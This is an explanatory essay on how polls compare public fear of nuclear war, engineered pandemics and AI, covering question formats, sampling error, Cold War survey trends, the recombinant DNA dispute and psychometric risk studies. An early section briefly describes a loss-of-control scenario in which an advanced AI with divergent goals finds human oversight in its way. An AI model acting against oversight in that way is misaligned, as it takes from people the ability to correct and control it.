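# How the public compares catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence

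## The three risks and how pollsters ask about them

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) are human-made dangers that could, at their worst, kill a large part of humanity. Pollsters have asked the public about nuclear war since 1945, about genetic engineering since the 1970s and about AI as a deadly threat since about 2016. Comparing these polls can help show which danger people fear most and whether they fear nuclear war less than they once did, but the comparison is difficult because the questions differ. The same person can answer "nuclear war" when asked what could wipe out the human race and "prices" when asked for the main problem facing the country. Most of the long series also come from the United States and Britain, so claims about how public opinion has changed over decades are mostly claims about Americans and Britons.

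### What people fear from each technology

A nuclear war would kill first through blast, heat and radiation, but its worst effect on the rest of the world might come later, from smoke. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, temperatures drop, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties at every step of this process. Nobody has good data on how much of a modern city would burn. The effects also depend heavily on how high the smoke rises, which current fire models are often too crude to predict. Rain and settling clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, more than today's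 stockpiles could supply, whereas the report's largest scenario has 2,000.

Estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill depend partly on how much soot researchers expect it to produce. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could end humanity, cites one modelling team that expects more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly, but would leave the survivors badly placed to deal with anything else.

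An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have modified or made, whether it escapes by accident or someone releases it on purpose. The influenza of 1918, a natural disease, killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, but to cause human extinction a disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural disease causing extinction on its own. The worry about biotechnology is that it could produce agents worse than any in nature, and that falling costs could put them within reach of small groups. One such group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agent. Researchers have described a "wildfire" pandemic, which would disrupt food, water, power and policing, and a "stealth" pandemic, which would infect most of humanity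 before anyone fell ill.

The feared catastrophe is less definite with AI. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI might push a military crisis towards escalation. It might speed up other dangerous research, including in biology. Humans might also build a system that plans better than they do and lose control of it, because its goals differ from theirs and human oversight stands in the way of those goals. Researchers discuss loss of control more than the other scenarios and tie it most directly to extinction. Because AI risk overlaps with the other two risks, poll answers can be hard to interpret. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus could reasonably choose either "a pandemic" or "artificial intelligence" from a list, and pollsters could not tell from the answer which fear lay behind it.

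### A disaster, the end of civilization and extinction

Researchers use "global catastrophic risk" for a risk of serious harm to people across the world, but the threshold for serious harm is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that one well-known proposal sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, which studies such risks, sets it at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed more than 10 million people but well under a tenth of humanity, so it meets only the lower threshold.

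"Existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a ruined world whose survivors never recover. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses definitions based on extinction and others based on the loss of humanity's potential. Congress used a narrower definition in a 2022 act, now part of the U.S. Code. It defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that ends in human extinction, and put events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization" under global catastrophic risk.

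These distinctions can reverse a ranking. Someone might give nuclear war a 30% chance of killing millions this century and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, but give AI a 10% chance of killing millions and a 2% chance of killing everyone. They could then say, without contradicting themselves, that nuclear war is more likely to cause a disaster and AI is more likely to cause extinction. Experienced forecasters do separate the two outcomes. In a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and of extinction at 1%. It is hard to know whether people answering a quick online poll take "extinction" to mean literally everyone dying or something more like "a horrible war".

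### Likelihood, severity, worry and salience

Even when surveys ask about the same outcome, they can measure at least four different things. Two are perceived likelihood, or how probable people think the event is, and perceived severity, or how bad they think it would be. Congress required "separate estimates" of likelihood and consequences when it ordered a federal assessment of these threats, according to the U.S. Code. Pollsters seldom ask about the two separately, so a respondent who calls nuclear war "a very serious threat" may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or both.

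Pollsters who ask people whether they are worried about a risk can get very different numbers from those who ask the same people what they expect to happen. In a poll of American adults from August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 22% of those with a job were very or fairly worried about what AI would do to it. The two answers are compatible because a person can expect the damage to fall on somebody else, and the same may hold for wars and epidemics.

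Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. Many people would call nuclear war the worst thing that could happen and still go months without thinking of it. A fall in salience can therefore be mistaken for a fall in fear when people are just thinking about the issue less often.

### The formats

YouGov's August 2025 poll is a good example of the format that dominates recent headlines. It gave respondents a list of possible causes and asked them to select up to three that were "most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), a meteor or asteroid (22%) and "robots / artificial intelligence" (16%). The list had a single entry for pandemics, so the results don't distinguish fear of an engineered virus from fear of a natural one.

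The 55% is the share who placed nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction. Even a respondent who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance could truthfully choose nuclear war. The same is true of the stricter version, in which the pollster allows only one choice. Both are closed questions, meaning that respondents pick from a given list, and both show how people rank the threats but not how much they fear them.

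Pollsters get closer to measuring the level of concern about each threat by asking about them one at a time. A respondent can be "very concerned" about all of them, and some are, which tends to bunch the results near the top of the scale.

An open question asks respondents to answer in their own words. It is the natural way to measure salience because the pollster doesn't suggest any answers. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) studied which issues Americans raise and concluded that AI risk is no longer a wholly niche concern but trails well behind nuclear weapons and the climate. Gallup and others have also asked an open question for decades, about the most important problem facing the country. Respondents may name inflation, immigration or the president instead of nuclear war, so many people may dread nuclear war even when almost nobody names it.

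Finally, a pollster can ask for a probability. Only this format produces numbers that readers can compare directly with a forecaster's. In an earlier survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, Rethink Priorities found that the most common answer was about 1%. Small probabilities are hard to elicit, however. A respondent who thinks in whole percentages won't give an answer between 0% and 1%, and the disagreement about extinction may fall entirely within that range.

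### One set of opinions, several results

An invented example shows how much the format alone can do. Take 100 people, all of whom consider nuclear war the likeliest cause of extinction. Forty of them would put AI third. If the pollster allows one choice, nuclear war scores 100% and AI scores 0%. If the pollster allows up to three, nuclear war still scores 100%, and AI scores as much as 40%. It reaches 40% only if all forty use their third choice, and real respondents often stop early. (In the August 2025 poll the percentages for the causes add up to 208, which comes to about 2.3 choices for each person who did not answer "don't know".)

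Suppose that a year later AI is in the news, and 30 of the 40 move it from third place to first. Nuclear war drops to second on their lists, even though their opinion of it has not changed.

| Format | Year | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| One choice | 2 | 70% | 30% |
| Up to three choices | 1 | 100% | up to 40% |
| Up to three choices | 2 | 100% | up to 40% |

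No one in the example fears nuclear war less, but a newspaper with the one-choice results would report that fear of it had dropped by 30 points. A newspaper with the three-choice results would report no change and miss that AI had become the leading fear of nearly a third of the sample. Asking each person to rate nuclear war on its own would settle whether fear of it had fallen. So if a poll has recently added AI to its list, a decline in nuclear war's share is weak evidence that people have become less afraid of it.

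### Whom the pollsters ask

In a probability sample, the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that includes almost everyone, and so knows the chance of picking each one. But nobody knows the chance that a selected person will agree to take part, as Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023) points out. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom join through advertisements and earn small rewards. The pollster picks a group that resembles the population and then weights the answers, counting those from under-represented groups more heavily. YouGov's *YG Matching and weighting basic description 2024* (2026) describes one way to pick the group, in which the pollster draws a random target sample from the population and then finds a similar panellist to stand in for each member.

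For the August 2025 poll, YouGov surveyed 1,128 adult citizens from its opt-in panel and weighted them by age, race, education, past vote and several other traits. The heaviest respondent counted about 98 times as much as the lightest. YouGov reported a margin of error of ±3.8 points. For a random sample of that size, the usual formula gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,128), or 2.9 points. Unequal weights reduce precision, so the standard correction multiplies that margin by √(1 + 0.851²), or 1.31, where 0.851 is the standard deviation of the weights, and this gives 3.8. If chance were the only source of error, about 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within 3.8 points of the true figure. By this measure, chance is unlikely to explain nuclear war's lead over climate change, but it could explain AI's one-point lead over volcanoes and tsunamis. For the 216 respondents aged 65 and over, the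 margin grows to about 9 points.

A margin of sampling error does not account for bias. In an example from Pew Research Center, a survey with a margin of 3 points and an upward bias of 10 will usually produce results between 7 and 13 points too high. The formula for the margin also assumes random selection, but members of opt-in panels select themselves. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American pollsters' professional association as calling a margin of sampling error for such samples "misleading". YouGov found fraudulent respondents in a 2024 survey that had seemed to show monthly churchgoing in England and Wales rising from 8% to 12% since 2018. The company admitted in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that they were enough to shift the key result by "a few points".

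With an error of that size, nuclear war, at 55%, would still rank first, but AI, at 16%, could easily drop a rank or two, since volcanoes and tsunamis were at 15% and a religious apocalypse at 12%. Trends within one pollster's series are more reliable than single results if the panel's faults stay the same from year to year, but that assumption has weakened. Langer cites a 2026 study of several online panels that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases in most of them, and in 41% in one.

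## 1945 to 1990: fear of nuclear war at its height

In 1944, before the Second World War had ended, American pollsters began asking people whether they expected another world war. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) counted some 200 such questions, nearly all from before 1964. The standard wording did not mention nuclear weapons, but most respondents probably had them in mind. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and reported that from 1946 on, between 63% and 79% of Americans believed any major war would be nuclear.

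People who expected a war did not necessarily worry about it much, though the Cold War is often remembered as a time when everyone lived in constant terror of the bomb. That memory can be checked against polls, because pollsters also asked about worry, the chances of survival and the country's main problem. The pollsters questioned only Americans, so the results don't measure fear in Britain or in West Germany, where much of the fighting would have taken place.

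### Expecting another world war

Gallup's most useful question was whether Americans thought their country would probably be in another world war within five years. Tom W. Smith, a survey researcher, published the results in a 1988 review of trends in nuclear anxiety, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) reprinted them with the question wordings. Before 1955 Gallup usually asked about the next year first and then about the next five, but Mueller found that pairing the questions made little difference to the answers.

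| Date | Expected a world war within five years | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 1950 | 65% | Fourth month of the Korean War |
| March 1951 | 76% | Chinese troops fighting in Korea |
| December 1952 | 54% | First American test of a hydrogen bomb |
| December 1954 | 50% | Fallout from a Pacific test in the news that year |
| August 1959 | 19% | Soviet leader about to visit the United States |
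| July 1960 | 47% | Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane |
| September 1961 | 53% | Berlin crisis |
| April 1963 | 24% | Six months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | American build-up in Vietnam |

The hydrogen bomb had little visible effect on these figures. It was hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, yet expectations of war fell while both sides were acquiring it. They also did not jump after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which proved that its rockets could reach America. In November, Gallup found that 34% expected war, compared with 35% in April, when the question was worded slightly differently. The new weapons made war more terrible, but Americans seem to have judged its likelihood by how the two governments were behaving.

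Mueller tested this by comparing the polls with the front page of the *New York Times*. Two other researchers had scored each day's news from 1946 to 1963 for belligerent and conciliatory acts by either side, giving more weight to bigger headlines. The time span named in the question (six months, five years, a lifetime) accounted for 70% of the variation in the answers. Adding the news scores and the Korean War raised that to 90%. The amount of belligerence in the previous two months mattered most, and anything the West had done in the previous ten days added to the effect. The Korean War added about another 14 points until Stalin's death in March 1953. Unemployment had no detectable effect.

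A poll was under way when China entered the Korean War in November 1950. Among people interviewed between 24 and 27 November, 37% expected a world war within two years. Among those interviewed over the next five days, 58% did. But alarm fell quickly from its highest levels, and Mueller found the same after other crises.

The share of people who said they expected war depended on how the question was worded, so the 76% of March 1951 is not a count of people who were sure that war was coming. In the mid-1940s the Roper poll gave respondents a choice between "probably" another big war in 25 to 30 years and "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people expected war within 25 or 30 years on that wording than expected it within 10 years on the usual one. Mueller concluded that the questions could track changes in expectations but could not establish how many people really thought war was imminent.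 Expectations about timing also varied with education. By his estimates for the years outside the Korean War, about 1% of the college-educated expected war within six months, against 15% of those who had left after grade school, but roughly 64% of both groups expected one in their lifetime.

Many people in the early 1950s also thought they could survive a nuclear war. In a survey that Fiske cites from 1954, 68% believed that the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Respondents talked about morale, food shortages and broken transport, which suggests that they expected to survive, but about 40% rated their own chances as poor. Fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, encouraged interest in shelters, and Gallup found in 1960 that 72% favoured a law requiring every community to build public ones. Few people considered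 shelters a priority, however. In January 1963 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey institute at the University of Chicago, asked people to choose the most and least important of eight national issues. Fewer than 2% chose fallout shelters as the most important, and 41% chose them as the least important.

### The Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy announced on 22 October 1962 that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments reached a settlement on 28 October. No national poll from that week, the most dangerous of the period, asked people whether they expected war. Smith thinks that fear probably peaked then, but no national data confirm it.

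The best evidence comes from two Illinois communities where NORC interviewed 1,126 people in the spring and re-interviewed 547 of them between 27 October and 4 November. *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz, 1963) first reported on the study, and Smith returned to it forty years later. During the crisis, 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, compared with 28% in the spring. Yet only 11.5% had done anything differently because of Cuba, and only about 4% had done anything connected with safety or survival. When asked what had been most on their minds that week, 41% mentioned Cuba, but just 2% of all the worries people listed were about surviving a war. Fewer people had thought about death than in the spring (29% against 37%), and slightly more called themselves very happy. But good moods became less frequent, and most of those who had changed their drinking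 habits had changed them for the worse.

Smith contrasts this with the usual accounts of near-panic, many of which come from university campuses. A student at the University of Michigan recalled feeling "numb, afraid, and helpless". Both pictures may be accurate. The Illinois interviews began one day before the settlement, so most of them must have taken place after it, when people were relieved and perhaps inclined to play down how they had felt. Two Midwestern communities also can't be taken to represent Washington or Miami. The study is strong evidence that the crisis did not leave ordinary people traumatised, but weaker evidence of how they felt on the night of Kennedy's speech.

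Afterwards, fear fell below its previous level. In April 1963, only 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. People were apparently somewhat reassured by having come so close to war and avoided it.

### The quiet years

After 1963 the polling organisations almost stopped asking about world war. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that moved their nuclear tests underground, and relations between Washington and Moscow improved. By the end of 1964, 59% of Americans considered China a greater threat to peace than Russia, while 20% considered Russia the greater threat. The historian Paul Boyer titled his account of the years 1963 to 1980 *From Activism to Apathy*.

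The evidence that the public became apathetic is stronger than the evidence that it became less afraid. In the spring of 1976, during the quiet period, NORC asked half of a sample of Americans whether they expected the country to fight in a world war within ten years, and 43% did. It asked the other half about a "war" of any kind, and 57% expected one. Mueller's calculations imply an average of about 62% for the ten-year questions of 1947 to 1963, but pollsters asked many of those during the Korean War, which pushed the average up. So expectations of a world war had fallen since the early Cold War, but much less than the lack of press coverage and protest in 1976 would suggest.

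The gap in the record suggests that public interest in nuclear war had faded. Fiske notes that the number of surveys about nuclear war rose and fell with the number of magazine articles about it. Pollsters ask less about a danger when interest in it fades, so there is little data on how people feel about it during the periods when they think about it least.

### The peak of the early 1980s

US-Soviet relations worsened again at the end of the 1970s. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Ronald Reagan became president and expanded the American arsenal, and both sides prepared to place new missiles in Europe. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a master's thesis, gathered 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 on whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. On average, 40% of respondents thought so in 1982, the highest figure for any year, and 22.5% did in 1991. These averages combine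 questions about "the next few years" with questions about whether a nuclear war would ever happen, so they show the general trend but are too rough to establish which year fear was highest.

Powell also found a series of polls with constant wording, in which pollsters for *Time* magazine reminded respondents that "you can't worry about everything all the time" and then asked how much each of several things worried them personally. In June 1983, 51% said the possibility of nuclear war worried them a lot. The figure was 59% in September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after some 100 million people had watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Kansas City is destroyed. In November 1985, nearly 8 in 10 were still worried at least a little.

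According to Fiske, the share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor had risen since the 1950s from about 40% to about 70%, the only major change in Americans' beliefs about nuclear war in four decades. Even when *Newsweek*'s pollsters described a limited attack on military bases, in March 1982, 51% rated their chances as poor and only 9% as good. Another poll that month found that 53% would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war, and by November 1985 the figure was 63%. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs*, concluded from such surveys that Americans no longer thought their country could win a nuclear war or survive one.

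People in the early 1980s seem to have been less sure that a nuclear war would happen than people in the 1950s were about another world war. In 1954 the average respondent put the chance of another world war at about 50%. In the early 1980s the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear war in the respondent's lifetime was a third in Pittsburgh and a half in Chicago. The 1980s samples were local and the questions differed, so the decline may be small or not real. Fear of nuclear war was probably at its height in 1951 if fear means expecting a war soon, and in 1983 if it means expecting to die in one.

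### How often people thought about it

The same polls that found widespread worry suggest that most people did not live in constant terror. In the autumn of 1981, when the danger was often in the news, a *Newsweek* poll asked people which of three descriptions fitted them best. Only 18% chose the one about frequently thinking and worrying about nuclear war, though that share was equivalent to around 30 million American adults. Another 47% were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds.

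Nuclear war ranked even lower when surveys compared it with other problems. Powell found a survey from 8 December 1983 in which 18% named nuclear war or a related issue as the country's top concern and 52% named the economy. In the *Time* poll of the same date, 60% worried about nuclear war a lot. The average for nuclear issues over the whole year was 9%. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that Gallup's figure in January 1986 was 11%, behind unemployment and the fear of recession at 18%.

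Low salience is probably only part of the explanation, because nuclear war did not come first even when a survey put the danger of war on a list. In January 1963, three months after the Cuban missile crisis, NORC interviewers read out eight issues, and 24% of the public chose "danger of a world war", behind the 31% who chose communism in the United States. Gallup's open question two months earlier had drawn about the same share of answers on the threat of war in general or with Russia, plus another 31% about Cuba, but the comparison is loose because the crisis had faded in between.

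Graham (1989) reached a similar view in *The Politics of Failure* after reviewing more than 500 American surveys from 1938 to 1988. Almost everyone knew about nuclear weapons, but the public paid attention to them in "short bursts", which fits the Illinois interviews and the spikes Mueller described. For decades, Americans took the danger seriously whenever something reminded them of it, but most of the time they thought about other things.

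### Numbness or realism

Many psychiatrists and psychologists found this calm disturbing. People who put the chance of a nuclear war at one in three and expected to die in it were giving themselves about the same odds as a patient with a serious cancer. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in the 1960s, thought the survivors had stopped feeling in order to function amid so much death. He called this psychic numbing and argued that people who had never seen a nuclear explosion did something similar when they faced the prospect of one. In his view, a few people still had an imagination that could respond to dangers "which other people have become numb to".

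Lifton's interviews are strong evidence about survivors. For everyone else, he relied on literature, dreams and the visions of particular individuals, such as a nuclear physicist who had pictured skyscrapers crashing under a flaming sky. Fiske objects that such people may be exceptional. Patients who choose a therapist known as a peace activist may be exceptional too. The polls offer Lifton some support, since nearly half the public admitted to putting nuclear war out of their minds. So do people's descriptions of nuclear war, which included more about ruined buildings than about the dead and about twice as much abstract content as concrete. But people who deliberately avoid a subject because it upsets them aren't numb to it. Lifton's theory is also hard to refute if its supporters can count both fear and its absence as signs of underlying terror.

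Fiske's simpler explanation is that most people believed nothing they did would affect whether a nuclear war happened, and on that assumption it was reasonable to get on with their lives. She suspected that researchers who worried about nuclear war had assumed everyone else did too. A study of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984, which Powell describes, found that worry about nuclear war and despair were uncorrelated, which suggests that feelings were more varied than a single scale from numb to terrified allows. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be interested in politics and willing to take part. Despair, which meant believing that annihilation was likely and that humanity would not pull through, went with feelings of worthlessness and alienation.

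Fiske wanted researchers to combine in-depth interviews with representative samples, which could have shown whether people were as calm as they seemed. The Cold War ended soon afterwards and the field fragmented. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 suitable articles from the decades since, but these were mostly one-off studies, and there was no coherent research community. The disagreement between Lifton and Fiske remains open, though I don't think numbness is needed to explain why people with jobs and children seldom dwelt on a war they could not prevent.

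In his 1988 book *Nuclear Fear*, the historian Spencer Weart examined pictures and stories about nuclear energy and argued that much of the imagery was older than the bomb. Since the discovery of radioactivity, newspapers and novelists had been writing about death rays, mad scientists and atoms that could blow up the world, and H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. On this account, the explosion at Hiroshima gave a real object to fears that already existed, which would help explain why nuclear technology of every kind came to seem uncanny. Weart's material is good evidence of what writers and film-makers produced but much weaker evidence of what their audiences felt, because someone can enjoy a film about giant radioactive ants without being frightened afterwards.

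### The freeze movement

In the early 1980s a minority of Americans acted on their fear. The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 its supporters gathered in New York for what Powell describes as the largest political demonstration in the nation's history. Around the same time, crowds marched against the new missiles in Western European capitals.

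The freeze movement was big enough to worry President Reagan. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), a television programme broadcast days before that autumn's elections, covered Proposition 12, a California ballot measure in favour of a freeze. Voters narrowly passed it. The programme replayed a speech in which Reagan claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were "manipulating many honest and sincere people". A committee of Roman Catholic bishops had just recommended that the church reject any first use of nuclear weapons.

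Fiske reports that 77% of people supported a mutual nuclear freeze, with little variation by sex, age, income or education, but that very few wrote to a politician, gave money, joined a group or signed a petition. Those who did held only somewhat stronger opinions than everyone else. Unlike most people, they believed that citizens could prevent a nuclear war, and they often thought about one, which in practice meant several minutes a day. Survivalists, who stocked shelters and planned escape routes, also considered nuclear war likely. They believed that nobody could prevent it but that they could survive it, and they reported little worry.

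## 1973 to 1990: genetic engineering and what makes a technology frightening

Genetic engineering became a public issue before it had harmed anyone, because scientists working on it warned that it might. In 1973 researchers in California reported a practical way to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, inside a bacterium. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into these bacteria. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and nobody knew what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people.

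### From Asilomar to Cambridge

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume. Experiments that seemed riskier would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would still have to wait. The meeting was about accidents, because the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

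The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, turned the recommendations into rules for its grant-holders and released them on 23 June 1976. That evening the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, an old opponent of the university, questioned its biologists in a packed room, and Harvard scientists testified on both sides. After a second hearing in July, the council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier research and later extended the halt. It also appointed a board of residents, none of whom specialised in recombinant DNA, to study the matter. Early in 1977 the board recommended allowing the work under somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council agreed.

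The dispute then faded. Congress considered several bills and passed none. Years of experiments produced no known case of illness from a recombinant organism, the NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. But ecological questions became more important that year, when researchers proposed spraying crops with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress on science. The White House proposed a framework for regulating biotechnology in 1984 and revised it in 1986 (Fogleman, 1987, *Regulating Science*). The first small outdoor trials of engineered microbes took place in April 1987.

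Psychologists later treated the DNA dispute as an example of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody could remember an accident with recombinant DNA, but scientists who explained why a laboratory needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria led listeners to imagine one. This may explain why the scientists were at first praised as responsible for their warning, but some of them later ended up defending themselves before a city council. The council hearing doesn't show that the country as a whole was frightened, since the people who filled the chamber had chosen to come.

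### What Americans thought in 1986

The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987) reports on a national survey conducted after the dispute had calmed. Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge board, was one of the survey's advisers. The polling firm Louis Harris & Associates telephoned a probability sample of 1,273 adults between 30 October and 17 November 1986, about six months after the Chernobyl reactor accident.

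Only 35% of the public had heard or read at least a fair amount about genetic engineering, though 56% could give some meaningful explanation of it. While 19% had heard of any danger from genetically engineered products, 52% thought such products were at least somewhat likely to be a serious danger to people or the environment. At least 33% therefore thought a serious danger was at least somewhat likely without having heard of one.

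When interviewers named specific harms, 61% of respondents thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to create antibiotic-resistant diseases, 57% to cause birth defects, and 52% to damage the food supply. Fewer than one in five thought any of these harms was very likely. Antibiotic-resistant disease was the closest to an engineered pandemic. None of the harms involved a deliberate attack, which people came to fear more after the anthrax letters of 2001.

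The survey also asked whether each of five technologies would make life better or worse for people like the respondent.

| Technology | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Solar energy | 92% | 4% |
| Organ transplants | 87% | 9% |
| Genetic engineering | 66% | 22% |
| Robots and automation | 60% | 33% |
| Nuclear power | 51% | 43% |

The last three rows are an early comparison of biotechnology, clever machines and nuclear technology, but they are a poor guide to fear of catastrophe. They cover nuclear power rather than nuclear war, and "robots" in 1986 probably made people think of factory jobs. Genetic engineering compared fairly well with the other two, though people had become less enthusiastic about it since 1982. The share who expected it to make life "a lot better" had dropped from 32% to 18%, and the share who expected it to make life worse had risen from 16% to 22%. Attitudes to science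 in general had not worsened. *Mixed views of biotech*, a note in the journal *Science*, reported that 62% now thought the benefits of science would outweigh the risks, compared with 58% in 1980.

Nuclear technology also worried people more than genetic engineering did. Among all respondents, 46% were very concerned about radioactive discharges from power plants and 9% about the use of engineered microbes in farming. The gap was partly due to unfamiliarity, because 70% had never heard of the microbes. Among those who had heard of each problem, 54% were very concerned about the discharges and 30% about the microbes.

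The public's views on regulation look contradictory. *The Future of Biotechnology*, the last chapter of the OTA's report, records that 77% agreed the potential danger from altered cells and microbes was so great that strict regulations were necessary. But 55% agreed that the risks of genetic engineering had been greatly exaggerated, so at least 32% must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may simply have been agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out. People can also think a risk is exaggerated and still want the government to watch it.

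Despite their worries, 82% wanted research to continue and the same share would allow small outdoor experiments, but only 42% would let companies release engineered organisms on a large scale. Even if the test were in their own community, 53% would support it provided it posed no direct risk to humans, and another 14% did not care. (The report's summary gives 63%, apparently by mistake, since the detailed figures are 14% strongly and 39% somewhat in favour.) People were more wary of genetic engineering as an idea than of most of the uses interviewers described.

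### How psychologists measured fear

By the time of this survey, psychologists had spent a decade studying why some technologies frighten people more than their death tolls seem to warrant. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to infer how much risk people accept by looking at the risks society already tolerated. He concluded that people accept far greater risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly. Their approach became known as the psychometric paradigm.

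The researchers started with a list of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns, swimming and nuclear power. The group's 1979 article *Rating the Risks* describes a version in which respondents ranked the items from least to most risky and gave the least risky one a score of 10. They scored the others in proportion, so 12 meant 20% riskier than that item and 200 meant 20 times as risky.

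Respondents then rated every item on nine qualities:

- whether people face the risk voluntarily
- whether death is immediate or delayed
- whether those exposed know about the risk
- whether science understands it
- whether those exposed can control it
- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
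- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Averaging the answers across respondents produced a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each quality. Many of the columns rose and fell together. Hazards that people faced voluntarily, for example, also tended to seem well known and controllable. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping columns with a smaller number of underlying ones. Let *z*ᵢⱼ be the average rating of hazard *i* on quality *j*, rescaled so that each quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two factors, the model is

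*z*ᵢⱼ ≈ *a*ⱼ*D*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ*U*ᵢ

Here *D*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are the hazard's scores on the two factors, while *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, called loadings, measure how closely quality *j* is associated with each factor. The calculation finds the factors that reproduce as much of the variation in the table as possible. A further step, called rotation, turns the axes so that each quality is associated mainly with one factor, as far as the data allow. The researchers must decide for themselves what each factor means, by looking at which qualities have large loadings on it.

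In *Perception of risk* (1987), Paul Slovic summarised the group's later work, which covered 81 hazards and more qualities. He called the first factor dread risk. Hazards score high on it if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and if some people bear the danger while others get the benefit. The second was unknown risk, the degree to which a hazard seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science.

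### Nuclear war, reactors and DNA on the two scales

Nuclear war was at the top of the dread scale but near the middle of the unknown scale. People had known about the bomb for decades, and its first effects are immediate and obvious. Nuclear reactor accidents were almost as dreaded and less well understood, since radiation is invisible and can cause cancer years later. DNA technology was near the top of the unknown scale but only a little above the middle of the dread scale.

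Slovic found that dread was the better predictor of what people wanted from government. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated. The scales therefore predict stronger demands for regulating nuclear technology than for regulating DNA research. The OTA's figures on concern fit that ordering, but the OTA asked about strict regulation only for genetic engineering, so its survey can't show whether demands for regulation fit it too.

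The OTA survey offers separate evidence that uncertainty itself puts people off. It asked respondents about an engineered organism that would greatly increase farm production but might wipe out some local species of plants or fish. If the chance of losing those species was 1 in 1,000, 55% would approve its use, but only 46% would if the chance was "unknown, but very remote". Approval was lower even though many people would presumably take "very remote" to mean less than 1 in 1,000.

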